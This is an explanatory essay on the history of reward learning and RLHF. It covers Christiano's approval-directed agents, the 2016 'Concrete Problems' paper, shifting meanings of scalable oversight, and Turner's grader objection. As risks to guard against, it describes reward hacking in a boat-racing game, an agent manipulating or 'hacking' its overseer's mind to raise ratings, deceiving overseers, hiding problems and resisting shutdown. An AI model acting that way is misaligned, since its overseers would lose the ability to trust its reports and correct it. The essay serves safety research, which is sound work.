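# Safety motives behind reward learning in Paul Christiano's early writing and DeepMind's 2018 reward-modeling agenda

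## What reward learning is, and what would show why it was invented

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a method for training an AI system on people's judgments of its behavior. People compare or rate samples of what the system does, a second model learns to predict those judgments, and its predictions are used to train the system. Most people who know of RLHF know it through chatbots. OpenAI and its competitors used it to turn language models, which only continue a text, into assistants that follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. Its developers had been publishing on it for years before ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, and several of them worked in AI safety, the field that tries to prevent AI systems from doing serious harm. People disagree about whether RLHF was conceived as a first step toward supervising AI systems whose work people cannot judge unaided or as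 a way to make products behave well.

### Rewards, written and learned

Reinforcement learning trains a system, called an agent, by trial and error. The agent observes its surroundings and acts, and a formula called the reward function assigns a number to the result. A training algorithm then adjusts the agent's policy, the part that chooses actions, so that actions leading to a high total reward become more frequent. Board games come with a reward function because they have a winner. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a robot scrambling an egg, where the formula would have to use the robot's sensor readings and it is unclear how to write one.

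A reward formula can be nearly right and still produce behavior that nobody wanted. In OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), Jack Clark and Dario Amodei described an agent the company had trained on CoastRunners, a boat-racing video game that awards points for hitting targets along the course but not for progress around it. The researchers assumed that a high score would go with finishing the race. Instead, the agent learned to circle in a lagoon, knocking over the same three targets each time they reappeared, while its boat caught fire and rammed other boats. It scored on average 20 percent higher than human players. Researchers call this reward hacking, which means scoring well on the reward signal through behavior its designers did not want. A stronger training algorithm would not have fixed this, because the agent was already good at what the formula rewarded.

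RLHF replaces the written reward formula with a learned one. People compare pairs of short samples of the agent's behavior and choose the better one in each pair. A reward model learns from these choices to predict how highly a person would judge a given piece of behavior. Reinforcement learning adjusts the policy to score well with the reward model, and people then compare samples from the new policy. When engineers apply the method to language models, they usually also keep the policy from drifting too far from the model they started with, as the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains. The reward model saves labor because it can rate any number of samples that no person looks at.

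The people in this history did not invent reward learning. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a book on the method, traces it back to TAMER, a system in which people scored an agent's actions and a model learned from the scores. Christiano and colleagues acknowledged a long line of such work and described their own contribution as scaling human feedback up to deep reinforcement learning, which uses agents built from large neural networks. The historical question is therefore why these researchers made an existing academic technique work on modern systems.

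### Two meanings of "scalable oversight"

Much of the argument about those motives depends on what "scalable oversight" means, and the phrase has changed its meaning. Later authors trace it to *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016), in which six researchers at Google Brain, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley set out five practical problems about accidents in machine learning. One of the five, scalable oversight, arises when a designer knows the right objective, or can find out by asking a person, but asking very often is impractical. The aim is then "safe behavior even given limited access to the true objective function".

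"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" uses an office-cleaning robot as its running example. The robot should throw away candy wrappers but put aside stray cellphones. Asking the staff whether they have lost anything is a good check, but nobody can ask about every object. The best measure of the robot's work might be how happy the user would be after inspecting the office for a few hours. Training needs far more feedback than such inspections can provide, so designers fall back on quicker measures, such as whether any dirt is visible. A robot trained on that measure may sweep the mess under the rug. In this example, a person can judge the work correctly after a few hours of inspection, and the only obstacle is a shortage of time and money.

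Amodei and colleagues proposed studying the problem through semi-supervised reinforcement learning, in which the agent sees its reward on only a small fraction of occasions but has to perform well on all of them. The first approach they listed was to train a model to predict the reward and use its estimates on the remaining occasions. They suggested starting with a simple balancing task, with the reward visible in a random 10 percent of attempts, then moving to Atari games, and then to something harder such as robot locomotion, perhaps with a person supplying the rewards directly. The 2017 preference-learning experiment was close to what they had proposed the year before. It used Atari games and simulated robots, with human feedback on less than 1 percent of the agent's interactions, so it was a test of oversight in the sense of learning from sparse feedback.

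*Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) defined scalable oversight differently, as supervising AI systems that may be better than people at most of the skills a task requires. More time spent inspecting the work may not help in this case, because the person lacks the knowledge to tell good work from bad. Paul Christiano, a co-author of both the 2016 and 2017 papers, had given an example in an undated blog post called *Scalable AI control*. A user trains a learning system by pressing a button that delivers reward. If the system becomes a world-class party planner, the user can reward only the plans that look good, which may not be the good ones. Christiano called a technique scalable if it keeps working as AI systems become more capable, whereas the 2016 paper was about scaling oversight to a larger amount of behavior.

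Bowman and colleagues, most of them at the AI company Anthropic, cited the 2016 paper as the source of their later sense of the term. Dario Amodei and Chris Olah co-wrote both papers, so they may already have had that sense in mind in 2016. They may equally have read a newer concern back into the older work.

An experiment by Bowman and colleagues shows how similar the two problems can be. They wanted tasks on which specialists succeed and laypeople do not, and gave participants a chatbot that often made mistakes. One set of 100 questions came from MMLU, a collection of exam questions, many of which require specialized knowledge. The other asked about short stories of some 5,000 words, with a five-minute limit. Using the chatbot, participants beat the chatbot's own score by about 10 percentage points and their unaided scores by up to 36. The results cover only four people per task, after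 the researchers excluded one person from each group who did too well alone for the design to make sense. Only the exam questions were truly beyond a layperson's ability. Half an hour of reading would have been enough to answer the story questions, so they are an example of the 2016 problem, in which oversight is possible but takes too much time.

A method can therefore solve the first problem and be only a starting point for the second. A reward model applies a person's judgment to a vast number of actions but does not improve that judgment. If the person is reliably fooled, the model learns to predict their mistaken judgments. Bowman and colleagues expected future techniques to build on RLHF, but thought that it would need further development for models that know things people do not, or that are acting to mislead them. The later sense of the term is now the usual one. *The 2026 Singapore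 Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) uses it for techniques by which less capable systems might oversee and control more capable ones. RLHF went into products years ago, but *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reports no documented case of a leading AI company using one of the more ambitious methods in production.

### Four claims inside one question

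Somebody who holds that researchers developed RLHF "for safety" may mean any of the following:

1. Concern about safety moved the authors.
2. The authors saw reward learning as a stage on the way to something further.
3. That further thing was the oversight of systems beyond human ability.
4. Usefulness and commerce played no part.

Evidence for one of these is not evidence for the others. Writing about the boat race, Clark and Amodei listed human feedback among the research directions that might reduce such failures, and thought that a very small amount of it might have kept the boat from going in circles. They recorded this safety motive six months before the experiment. But a person could have that motive and regard the learned reward as the whole remedy, so it isn't evidence about a later stage.

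It is just as easy to read too much into the word "step". Amodei and colleagues wrote that semi-supervised reinforcement learning "might be a strong first step towards providing scalable oversight". In 2016 "scalable oversight" meant getting by on little feedback, though to a reader of the 2020s the sentence looks like a plan for superhuman machines. OpenAI and DeepMind, the two companies behind the 2017 experiment, each announced it in a post. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) presented removing hand-written goals as one step towards safe AI. In DeepMind's post, *Learning through human feedback*, Leike, Martic and Legg (2017) also wrote of first steps, towards a system that non-experts can teach without giving much feedback.

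Evidence about oversight beyond human ability has to be more specific. Christiano's January 2017 slides, which share the title *Scalable AI control* (2017) with the blog post, provide some. They outline a scheme in which an expert trains a weak agent, then the expert and agent work together and think for longer to reach better decisions, and the process repeats. The supervisor's ability is meant to grow along with the agent's. The slides are good evidence about Christiano's thinking five months before the experiment appeared, but much weaker evidence about the five other people who wrote the 2017 paper.

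Usefulness did play some part in the early work. Directly after their remark about a first step, Amodei and colleagues added that the work would probably be useful for reinforcement learning apart from safety, and Christiano and colleagues opened their paper with the hope of extending the reach of machine learning. But neither remark concerns a product, and usefulness can itself be part of a safety argument. In his slides, Christiano requires the safe version of an AI system to be nearly as efficient as the ordinary version, because developers will otherwise have an incentive to skimp on safety. Usefulness as a condition of safety and usefulness to other researchers are both different from product tuning, which means adjusting a model so that customers find it useful and acceptable. Only evidence of product tuning would support the view that RLHF began as a commercial tool.

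### The documents and their weight

The main documents, in order of date, are these:

- 2014: Christiano's post on approval-directed agents, which choose the action they expect an overseer to rate most highly.
- About 2015 to 2016: further posts by Christiano, among them *Scalable AI control* and *Concrete approval-directed agents*.
- June 2016: *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, by Dario Amodei, Chris Olah, Jacob Steinhardt, Paul Christiano, John Schulman and Dan Mané.
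- December 2016: the boat-race post, by Jack Clark and Dario Amodei.
- January 2017: Christiano's slides.
- June 2017: *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, by Paul Christiano, Jan Leike, Tom Brown, Miljan Martic, Shane Legg and Dario Amodei, with the two companies' announcements.
- October 2018: the paper on iterated amplification, by Paul Christiano, Buck Shlegeris and Dario Amodei.
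- November 2018: *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018), DeepMind's agenda, by Jan Leike, David Krueger, Tom Everitt, Miljan Martic, Vishal Maini and Shane Legg. It proposes recursive reward modeling, in which trained agents help people to judge the next agent.
- 2019 to 2022: OpenAI's papers applying RLHF to language models, with Christiano among the authors.
- 2023: Christiano's essay looking back on the effects of RLHF.

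Christiano and Amodei worked on the 2016 paper, the experiment and iterated amplification, and Leike, Martic and Legg worked on both the experiment and DeepMind's agenda. This overlap makes it reasonable to use one document to interpret another, within limits, since six co-authors may each have had different reasons for writing a paper.

A text from before the June 2017 experiment can show that an author already had a purpose in mind, while a later text can only suggest it, because people find new uses for their work and then remember having intended them. By 2023, the wish to claim credit or avoid blame could also have affected what people wrote. Several of the early posts survive in copies that carry no date. An index page, *Paul Christiano's AI control blog*, gives its last edit as 2 February 2016, and a copy of the index lists *Scalable AI control* among the posts. This suggests that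 the post was written well before the experiment but doesn't prove it, because such a list can grow after the page's last edit.

What authors emphasize also depends on their audience. Olah (2016), in *Bringing Precision to the AI Safety Discussion*, introduced *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* by calling most earlier discussion of AI risk "very hypothetical and speculative", and the paper says that discussing accidents does not require invoking superintelligent agents. It was written for machine-learning researchers, many of whom distrusted talk of superintelligence, so its scant mention of superhuman systems is poor evidence that its authors gave them no thought. Other settings gave authors reason to put safety first. Christiano's blog had a grant from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, and OpenAI's 2017 announcement closed by inviting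 readers to join its safety team.

A paper's technical design is often better evidence of why a method was invented than its opening statement of motivation. In *Concrete approval-directed agents*, a human operator scores the actions that an agent proposes, and can first have any number of AI assistants look for faults in them. The assistants require extra effort and complicate the scheme. There would be little reason to include them without expecting that the operator would at some point be unable to judge the actions alone.

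## Approval-directed agents: choosing the action an overseer would rate highest

Paul Christiano first posted his proposal for approval-directed agents on 1 December 2014, according to a 2018 republication, two and a half years before the preference-learning experiment. *Approval directed agents* starts with a worry about goal-directed agents, which choose actions based on the outcomes they expect. Christiano wrote that if such agents became as smart as people, their goals might shape the future as much as human goals do. Most thinking about AI safety focused on how to give them goals that people would find agreeable. Christiano asked whether an agent could do the same useful work by choosing its actions in some other way.

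### Arthur and Hugh

Christiano described an AI agent called Arthur and its overseer, a person called Hugh. For each possible action, Arthur estimates the rating Hugh would give if he considered that action at length. Arthur then takes the action with the highest expected rating.

In *Abstract approval-direction*, a follow-up from about a year later, Christiano compared this rule with a goal-directed one. A goal-directed agent has a utility function, which assigns values to outcomes, and takes the action it expects to lead to the best one. The two kinds of agent can choose differently. In chess, a goal-directed program plays the move most likely to win, even if no person can see why it is good, whereas Arthur plays the move that Hugh would think is good.

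Hugh does not have to be present, because Arthur acts on a prediction of how Hugh would rate each action. One Hugh can therefore oversee many Arthurs and, as Christiano noted, spend his own time on other things.

Under this arrangement, whichever of Arthur and Hugh is weaker limits the quality of the decisions. Arthur will not carry out even a brilliant plan unless Hugh would recognize it as good and Arthur can tell that he would. Christiano had several ideas for improving Hugh's judgment. Since the rating is hypothetical, it can be the rating Hugh would give after far more thought than any real decision is worth, with powerful computers, many assistants and the benefit of hindsight.

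Hugh can also rate much smaller steps. In chess, he might rate Arthur's choices about which lines of play to explore, and let those choices determine the final move. An agent that makes billions of small decisions a second, each with Hugh's careful thought behind it, could be much smarter than Hugh. It might even make decisions too subtle for him to understand, which Christiano counted as an advantage. But Hugh would then be rating only the steps, and whether he would approve of the result depends on whether good steps produce a good result. Christiano assumed that they do if Hugh's judgments are coherent.

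Finally, Christiano proposed improving the overseer as the agent improves. Arthur, the agent, could advise Hugh, the overseer, on how to define a better overseer, help him while he is rating, or oversee a more powerful successor. Christiano expected people to begin with simple agents and overseers and scale up both in parallel. He thought this would work if each overseer approved of moving to a better one and could recognize which changes were improvements.

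### Why actions might be easier to judge than outcomes

Giving a goal-directed agent a good goal requires someone to say which futures are good. Christiano argued in the follow-up that this is too hard for anyone. A whole future may span billions of years and contain societies as strange to us as ours would be to the first farmers. Judging it well might require knowledge humanity does not yet have, and answers to every open question about what people value.

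Judging an action requires less knowledge than judging its outcome. Christiano's example is an AI choosing between two boxes, one of which contains a diamond. To judge the outcome, an overseer has to find out where the diamond is. To judge the choice, the overseer only has to work out which box is more likely to hold it, given the AI's evidence and the time it has to think. If the evidence gives box A a 70 percent chance, the overseer should approve of choosing A, and the AI could not have done better by aiming at the diamond directly. The overseer must therefore know everything the AI knows, but nothing more. This is easy with a weak AI, and the whole difficulty lies in doing it with a strong one. Christiano left open whether people with AI assistants could understand everything that their AI systems understand.

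Christiano also thought that approval-direction would require its designers to commit to fewer assumptions in advance. An agent given the wrong goal may never correct it by itself, and its designers may also have built in a bad theory of decision-making or bad starting assumptions about the world. Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studied the theory of rational agents, wanted to settle such questions before anyone built powerful AI. Christiano replied that the designers of an approval-directed agent could leave many of them open. If the current best theory of decision-making recommended something repugnant, the overseer would disapprove and the agent would not do it.

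The same reasoning applies to an instruction to switch off. A goal-directed agent may calculate that it would serve its users better by staying on, which gives it a reason to resist. An approval-directed agent predicts how the user would rate resisting, and shuts down if the user would prefer that. Christiano took a more extreme case from Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's co-founder, in which an AI considers taking a user's brain apart to learn what the user wants. An approval-directed agent would need only a crude model of people to predict that the user would not approve.

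Mistakes in the design should also do less damage. Suppose Hugh feels apathetic and would rate actions only superficially. Arthur then works halfheartedly, and Hugh soon notices. Christiano argued that if Hugh had made a comparable mistake in writing down a goal, the agent would work against him and would have a motive to hide the problem, because he might correct it. Arthur has no motive to hide problems unless Hugh would approve of hiding them.

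This argument depends on Arthur having the right overseer. Christiano noted that the specification of "Hugh" could accidentally pick out some other intelligent judge. That judge would have reason to approve only of actions that looked reasonable to the real Hugh, because otherwise Hugh would find the bug and the judge would lose its influence. Arthur would then be deceiving Hugh on the judge's behalf. Christiano thought it unlikely that anyone would specify a second human-level mind by accident, but he considered an Arthur built by learning from examples especially exposed to this kind of problem.

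### Three ways to define approval

Christiano did not know what a sophisticated AI would look like inside, so he imagined three kinds of black box that did the hard thinking and asked how a programmer could use each one to get Hugh's ratings.

The most convenient system for building an approval-directed agent would answer questions in ordinary language. The programmer would ask it how Hugh, the overseer, would rate an action on a scale from 0 to 1 if he understood the situation and had a few hours to think. Arthur, the agent, would repeat the question for every available action and take the one with the highest expected rating. The programmer could give Arthur a wiser overseer by describing one in the question.

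At the opposite extreme, the box handles only exact mathematical statements, such as that a certain algorithm returns a certain output. The programmer then needs a formal definition of Hugh and of what he would conclude on reflection. Christiano had written some such definitions and was "pretty hesitant" about them, though he found it promising that any progress was possible in such an extreme case.

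A still harder case, in his view, was a box that only learns from labeled examples. It sees some inputs with their correct outputs and predicts the output for a new input. Nobody can tell such a box what "Hugh's approval" means, so Hugh has to show it, in the following way:

1. Arthur keeps a probabilistic model of its own observations and of the ratings that belong to each moment.
2. At each step, Arthur takes the action with the highest predicted rating for that step, and then records what it observes next.
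3. Hugh may enter a rating for any action at any step, including actions that Arthur did not take.
4. Arthur updates its model, and the process continues.

This is the closest of the three to RLHF, because Arthur's model of the ratings serves as a reward model. But Arthur uses the model's predictions each time it acts, whereas RLHF uses the reward model's scores to train a policy that then acts without them.

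Christiano felt "less comfortable" with learning from examples than with the other two and would not have used it where much was at stake. A reader of the post soon raised the concern that an agent trained to maximize the ratings somebody types in might learn to seize the keyboard or manipulate the person typing. Christiano replied that Arthur would have no direct incentive to do this, and gave an example with two actions, X and Y. Taking X causes Hugh to raise all his ratings by 0.2, but Hugh always rates Y 0.1 higher than X. Suppose he normally gives X 0.5 and Y 0.6, so that after X the ratings are 0.7 and 0.8. An agent that maximizes the rating it will actually receive compares 0.7 for taking X with 0.6 for taking Y, and takes X. Arthur compares both actions under the same set of ratings, so it takes Y, which is rated 0.1 higher whichever set it expects.

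The protection fails if manipulation would reverse Hugh's preferences. Suppose that Hugh rates doing nothing 0.9 and hacking his mind 0.1, but that a hacked Hugh would give the opposite ratings. Arthur has to predict which Hugh will give the ratings. If it puts the probability of a hack at p, the expected rating of hacking is 0.1(1 − p) + 0.9p, and that of doing nothing is 0.9(1 − p) + 0.1p. Hacking scores higher when p is above one half, so an Arthur that expects to hack Hugh has a reason to do it. Christiano admitted it was hard to know what would happen in such a case. He relied more on two other safeguards: keeping each action too small to contain a whole attack, and defining approval as the rating Hugh would give if the action had not taken place.

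Christiano also had doubts about how to train such an agent. If engineers searched through many possible agents, treating each as a black box and keeping those that behaved well, they would have little data on approval and no control over how the agents worked inside. An agent that won approval in every test might not seek it elsewhere, just as evolution selected humans for reproduction but humans don't reliably maximize their number of offspring. In 2014 he thought this kind of search probably could not produce approval-directed agents, and that people were unlikely to build powerful AI that way.

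Christiano later changed his mind about both the search and the examples. In notes in the republished version, one of which mentions work he hoped to publish by the end of 2016, he wrote that approval-directed agents probably could come out of black-box search or of gradient descent, the step-by-step adjustment used to train neural networks. He now wanted to handle this setting, and he considered learning from examples the closest match to it. In the follow-up post, he had already preferred supervised learning, or training on labeled examples, because it turned a speculative scheme into "something we could literally build today". Learning from examples, the part of the 2014 post that most resembles RLHF, was the part he trusted least when he wrote it, but within about two years he had made it the center of his plans.

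### How Hugh should rate: the bridge

Arthur's behavior depends on how Hugh scores actions. Christiano showed that the obvious rule, giving the best action a 1 and every other action a 0, can make Arthur reckless even when Arthur predicts Hugh's scores correctly.

Arthur is deciding whether to drive across a bridge, and estimates a 1 percent chance that the bridge will collapse. It also believes that Hugh knows for certain whether the bridge will hold. If it will, driving across is the best action, and Hugh would rate driving 1 and a detour 0. If it will collapse, he would rate driving 0 and the detour 1. Arthur does not know which case it is in, so it takes the average:

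- driving: 0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × 0 = 0.99
- detour: 0.99 × 0 + 0.01 × 1 = 0.01

Arthur drives despite a 1 percent risk of disaster. The ratings record only which action is better in each case, not how much better, so saving a little time counts as much as saving a life.

One remedy is for the ratings to reflect the consequences. Suppose Hugh rates a collapse 0, a safe crossing 1, and the detour 0.999 whether or not the bridge would have held, because a detour is a very small loss compared with a collapse. Driving across still has an expected rating of 0.99, but the detour now has 0.999, so Arthur takes the detour. With these numbers, Arthur would cross only if it thought the chance of collapse was below one in a thousand.

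The other remedy is for Hugh to set aside his own knowledge and rate actions based only on what Arthur knew. He would approve of driving only if Arthur knew that the bridge was safe. Christiano thought that Hugh should probably do both, and that either would be easier if Hugh understood what Arthur was thinking and which possibilities it was considering. An overseer who sees only the action, and judges it with knowledge the agent lacked, can accidentally reward a gamble. Christiano added that in high-stakes settings, Hugh should sometimes approve only of Arthur stopping to ask the real Hugh, even when Arthur already knows the answer, so that Arthur also asks when it wrongly believes it knows.

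### Approval for the wrong reasons

Hugh, the overseer, will sometimes rate a bad action highly because he does not understand it, and an agent that searches for the highest rating will tend to find those actions. Christiano saw this problem in 2014 and answered that the internal decisions of Arthur, the agent, could be approval-directed too. Arthur would carry out a calculation because Hugh would approve of it. Hugh would not approve of a search for mistakes in his own ratings, so Arthur's reasoning would not include one.

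The chain has to end somewhere, since a program cannot evaluate what Hugh would think each time it moves a number in memory. Christiano compared this with goal-directed agents, whose lowest-level operations also follow fixed instructions that somebody chose because they seemed likely to help. One reader complained that the proposal only moved Hugh's errors down a level. Christiano replied that trouble arises only if there is a goal-directed level beneath the lowest approval-directed one. But he also called this issue his largest concern with the scheme, because approval-directed behavior built from approval-directed parts might be more brittle than goal-directed behavior.

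In the follow-up, Christiano distinguished between rating each of an agent's internal steps separately and having each step serve to raise the rating of the final action. He preferred separate ratings, and suggested that backpropagation, which works out how each part of a neural network should change, could be a crude way of supplying them. If it is too crude, engineers end up with steps that serve the final rating. Christiano did not think this a serious problem, but it means the agent can benefit from exploiting the errors of Hugh, the overseer. Nobody rates a neural network's internal steps one by one, so his answer describes a property designers would like an agent to have more than a method for producing it.

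Christiano conceded in *Abstract approval-direction* that training on real people's ratings brings a related danger. A proposed action might be so well adapted to winning approval that just looking at it would distort the overseer's judgment. He noted that some safety researchers considered this a reason to reject the approach altogether.

### Can a machine predict what people approve of?

Everything Arthur does depends on a model of Hugh, and Yudkowsky doubted that the model would generalize safely. As Christiano reported the objection, a machine studying human choices might infer that people approve of whatever maximizes some quantity, but get the quantity slightly wrong. If killing its users scored highest on the learned quantity, the machine could kill them, predicting that they would approve.

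Christiano thought such a prediction would be comically bad, and that an AI able to act effectively in the world should at least notice that it was uncertain. Even a very vague understanding of people is enough to guess that they do not want to be killed. He believed that many interpretations of human preferences close to the right one are good enough, because almost all of them include asking the user and not manipulating them. An agent that starts with any of these can then be corrected. A commenter, Ryan Carey, accepted this for actions that resemble what people ordinarily do. However, an agent that searches for the highest-scoring action may find an extreme, unfamiliar one where the model is wrong.

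A similar exchange concerned a "pseudo-genie", a system that acts on predictions of what its operator would answer instead of asking each time. Someone claimed that it could fail catastrophically only if it predicted wrongly or if a system that really asked would also fail. Yudkowsky (2015) replied that this seemed true "so long as nothing goes wrong". Simulating the answers can change the operator's situation, because an operator whose last 99 answers were simulated doesn't know what has been happening, as one who had really given them would, and may respond differently to the next question.

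Christiano saw the disagreement as an empirical question about what is hard for machines to learn. Yudkowsky worried that experiments might not settle it in time. He thought a small system might appear to have learned what people want only because the test problems resembled the training problems, and the mistake might not show until a powerful system was already acting. Present evidence doesn't settle the argument, because it is about systems that can outthink the people checking them. For the same reason, accurate prediction of human judgments in a game or a chat is weak evidence about the case that worried Yudkowsky.

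### Optimizing against a grader

In 2022 Alex Turner, an AI safety researcher, made a more general case against agents like Arthur. He imagined a mother who wants her son to work hard and behave well at school. She could make him care about doing that, or about doing what she would evaluate as that. While she is smarter than her son, the two goals lead to much the same behavior. But as a son with the second goal grows smarter, he discovers what sways her judgment. For example, she has a crush on the gym teacher, so she slightly overrates plans that involve the gym teacher. Eventually he finds plans that she would rate extremely highly but that have nothing to do with school.

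The mother's evaluation is what Turner called a grader. An agent that cares only about the grade looks for inputs that fool the grader, and the more options it considers, the more likely it is that the highest-graded one won because of a grading error. Turner was about 95 percent confident that nobody will train a grader that is secure against an equally intelligent agent, and about 90 percent confident even if the grader is reasonably smarter. If he is right, keeping the overseer one step ahead, as Christiano hoped to do, would not be enough. Turner acknowledged that an approval-directed agent chooses among single actions, which are far fewer than long plans, and that the problem should be mild when there are few options. But if an action can be three paragraphs of English, he expected a smart agent to find actions that exploit the grader.

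Rohin Shah, another safety researcher, replied that the alternative had a similar weakness. In trying to teach her son to value hard work, the mother may instead teach him to value difficulty, so that he takes harder and harder courses and gets worse and worse grades. Shah argued that a slightly wrong value can lead a powerful agent astray just as a slightly wrong grader can, and he thought Turner had examined only the grader's risk when the two should be compared. He also thought that a grader need only be good enough that the agent cannot exploit its remaining errors. Turner answered that values do not have to be perfect, because an agent that cares about diamonds does not want to fool itself about diamonds.

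Turner's objection applies more directly to the 2014 proposal than to RLHF. He exempted grading an agent's behavior to train it, since the grades then shape the agent without necessarily becoming what it wants. But Arthur's purpose, by definition, is to find the action with the highest predicted grade. Christiano's best defense is that Hugh must also approve of Arthur's internal steps, which would rule out the search for errors. However, this is the part of the proposal Christiano was least sure anyone could build.

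A 2026 essay, *“Act-based approval-directed agents”, for IDA skeptics*, offers a different defense of approval-directed agents. It rejects IDA (iterated distillation and amplification), Christiano's later scheme for training agents with ever more capable overseers. Instead, it takes up researcher Abram Demski's suggestion that the key is when the human judges a plan. Brainwashing the human is a good plan for an agent that aims at the approval it will receive later, but it scores low if the human judges the plan as he is now. The essay finds the same pattern in people who take pride in their honesty. Someone who admires an honest friend would love that friend's approval but recoils from winning it by deceit, because he imagines the friend being appalled by the idea.

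The essay leaves two difficulties unsolved. First, an AI would need to evaluate billions or trillions of plans, so a learned substitute has to rate them in place of the human, and its ratings will sometimes differ from the human's. A reward model addresses the shortage of human attention in this way, with the same risk. Second, the human's knowledge limits what the agent can do. If the agent is inventing new nanotechnology, its plans may involve concepts that the overseer has never heard of, and even an accurate imitation of the overseer would be unable to rate them. Christiano had described this limit in 2014, and he expected to deal with it by improving the overseer.

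### The purpose behind the 2014 post

Christiano wrote that he thought the idea "particularly important from the perspective of AI safety", and nearly every argument in *Approval directed agents* is about avoiding a powerful agent that works against people. He had this motive well before anyone applied RLHF to a modern system. He also proposed that the agents being overseen could help the overseer become more capable, so that oversight could extend beyond unaided human ability. This was about eighteen months before the phrase "scalable oversight" appeared, where it referred to overseeing agents with sparse feedback. This help is part of the design, since without it the overseer's limited ability would make approval-directed agents unattractive for the powerful systems that concerned him.

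Christiano also considered usefulness. He began with the economic and humanitarian benefits of automation, and the first of his three main concerns was whether an approval-directed agent would be as useful as a goal-directed one. He wrote that safety researchers should aim for behavior that is both safe and useful, but he did not discuss customers or a product.

Christiano also did not report an experiment. The closest he came was describing a program he had recently written, which used a mediocre rule of thumb to choose between two methods at each step of a calculation. He could instead have labeled some cases with the method he preferred and trained a model to predict his choice, with the program asking him for more labels when it needed them. This is a small example of learning from human judgments, unrelated to superhuman AI. Other researchers had trained agents on predicted human ratings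 before him, so the resemblance between Arthur and the 2017 system does not prove that one led to the other. The idea of an overseer who improves along with the agent is more distinctive of Christiano's thinking, but the 2014 post gives no procedure for training an agent under such an overseer.

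## The 2015 and 2016 posts: turning approval into a training signal

In 2014 Christiano had described how an agent should choose its actions, but not how to train one. He worked on training over the next two years in posts on what he called AI control, the problem of getting capable AI systems to do what their users want. In *Unsupervised learning and AI control*, he argued that researchers should assume only that they can train systems to do well at tasks where they can give feedback on performance, and should not rely on strong assumptions about how a system represents the world internally. Under that assumption, an overseer's approval has to take the form of scores that a training algorithm can use.

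### A proposer, a challenger and an operator

Christiano gave a full procedure in *Concrete approval-directed agents*. It uses two learning algorithms: A proposes actions, and B looks for bad proposals. Whenever the system has to act, it follows these steps:

1. A proposes an action. In 99 percent of cases the system simply takes it and moves on.
2. In the other 1 percent, B decides whether to challenge the proposal. If B lets it pass, the system takes the action and B gets a payoff of 0.
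3. If B challenges the proposal, the system asks a human operator to judge both the proposal and the challenge.
4. The operator can call on any number of AI assistants to find possible faults in the proposal and weigh them up.
5. She gives A a score of 1 if the proposal seems good and −1 if it does not. B gets 1 or −1 depending on whether the challenge was appropriate.
6. The system takes no action on the challenged proposal, and A makes a new one.

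The assistants in step 4 are agents of the same kind, except that B can challenge everything they propose instead of 1 percent of it.

If B believes the operator will uphold a challenge with probability p, these payoffs give it an expected p − (1 − p), or 2p − 1, for challenging and 0 for not challenging. B should therefore challenge only when p is above one half, which saves the operator from looking at proposals that are probably fine. A learns only from the proposals the operator scores, so it chooses every action as if she were about to review it, even though she reviews at most one in a hundred.

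A and B also need a description of their situation. Christiano did not want this description to come from a memory that the network develops during training, because training would compromise the memory's format. He suggested that forgetting part of the history, or writing down something useful for later, could be actions that the operator scores like any other.

### The standard he set

Christiano wanted his method to be scalable, by which he meant that it would keep working predictably, and with acceptable extra effort, as the underlying learning algorithms improved.

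His criterion for success was also demanding. If people can automate a task at some cost c, an approval-directed agent should be able to do it for not much more than c, in a way that fits the operator's preferences. People count as able to automate a task if they can build a system that would do it for any reason at all, such as to earn money. Christiano imagined an AI that would design a rocket if that were the best way to maximize the number of paperclips. Anyone who can build such an AI should also be able to get a rocket design from an approval-directed agent, without side effects that the operator would be unhappy with. The criterion applies even to rockets too complicated for the operator to check herself.

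To meet it, the scheme would need AI systems that are nearly as good at explaining their choices as at making them. The explanations would have to be rigorous enough to separate correct actions from incorrect ones, though explaining could take longer than choosing. Christiano called this explicability and acknowledged that many AI systems could not explain themselves even in the weakest sense. Training a drone on how well it flies is much easier than building one that can tell an operator why a particular motor command was right.

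Christiano also required efficacy, meaning that the operator, with her assistants' help, can evaluate a proposal as if she were as smart as they are. This is stronger than the trivial sense in which a person with an AI is always as smart as the AI, because all direction has to come from the operator's own choices. She can train her assistants however she likes, but nobody gives her the right answers to check them against.

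Finally, the evaluation has to be secure, which Christiano called soundness. Otherwise, A could learn to propose useless actions that withstand criticism. The operator can find and correct some weaknesses by running the evaluation and seeing which attacks succeed, but this does not help with attacks so damaging that even a few successes would be unacceptable.

Christiano noted that explicability and efficacy are easy to satisfy when direct feedback is available, because the operator can let the AI do the task and score the result. Explanations become difficult when a person may not be able to tell whether the AI succeeded, when the task takes a very long time, or when a demonstration would give the AI a chance to interfere with the evaluation. He designed the assistants mainly for these cases, which fall under scalable oversight in the term's later sense of supervising AI on tasks beyond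 human ability.

The operator also needs a way to get assistants good enough to help. Christiano proposed bootstrapping, in which people work with one version of a learning system to understand the behavior of the next. He thought this might be necessary even to explain what the AI systems of the time were doing, and he knew of no research on it.

### Predicting the ratings

In the procedure with A and B, the operator's scores train the two learners directly, without a separate reward model. Christiano described a reward model in another post, *Efficient feedback*, using the example of a system that answers questions in ordinary language.

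Engineers could train such a system on a database of human answers, but an answer unlike the human one then gets no reward, however good it is. Because the system has to answer as a person would, it also doesn't learn to outperform people on questions it finds easy, or to say it doesn't know when a person would know the answer. Alternatively, people could rate the system's own answers. This takes a lot of human work, because ratings of one system's answers are of limited use for training another. Even a single system's answers change as it learns, so people have to keep rating them.

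Christiano suggested training an evaluator to predict people's ratings and using it to train the question-answering system, with both learning at the same time. This is the core of RLHF. He called the approach "very straightforward" but suspected that making it work well would be challenging and informative.

He also considered whether the evaluator should score each answer or compare several answers. People may want to become stricter as the system improves, and they would then have to keep adjusting the scores, but a model that compares answers can stay the same. The 2017 experiment used comparisons.

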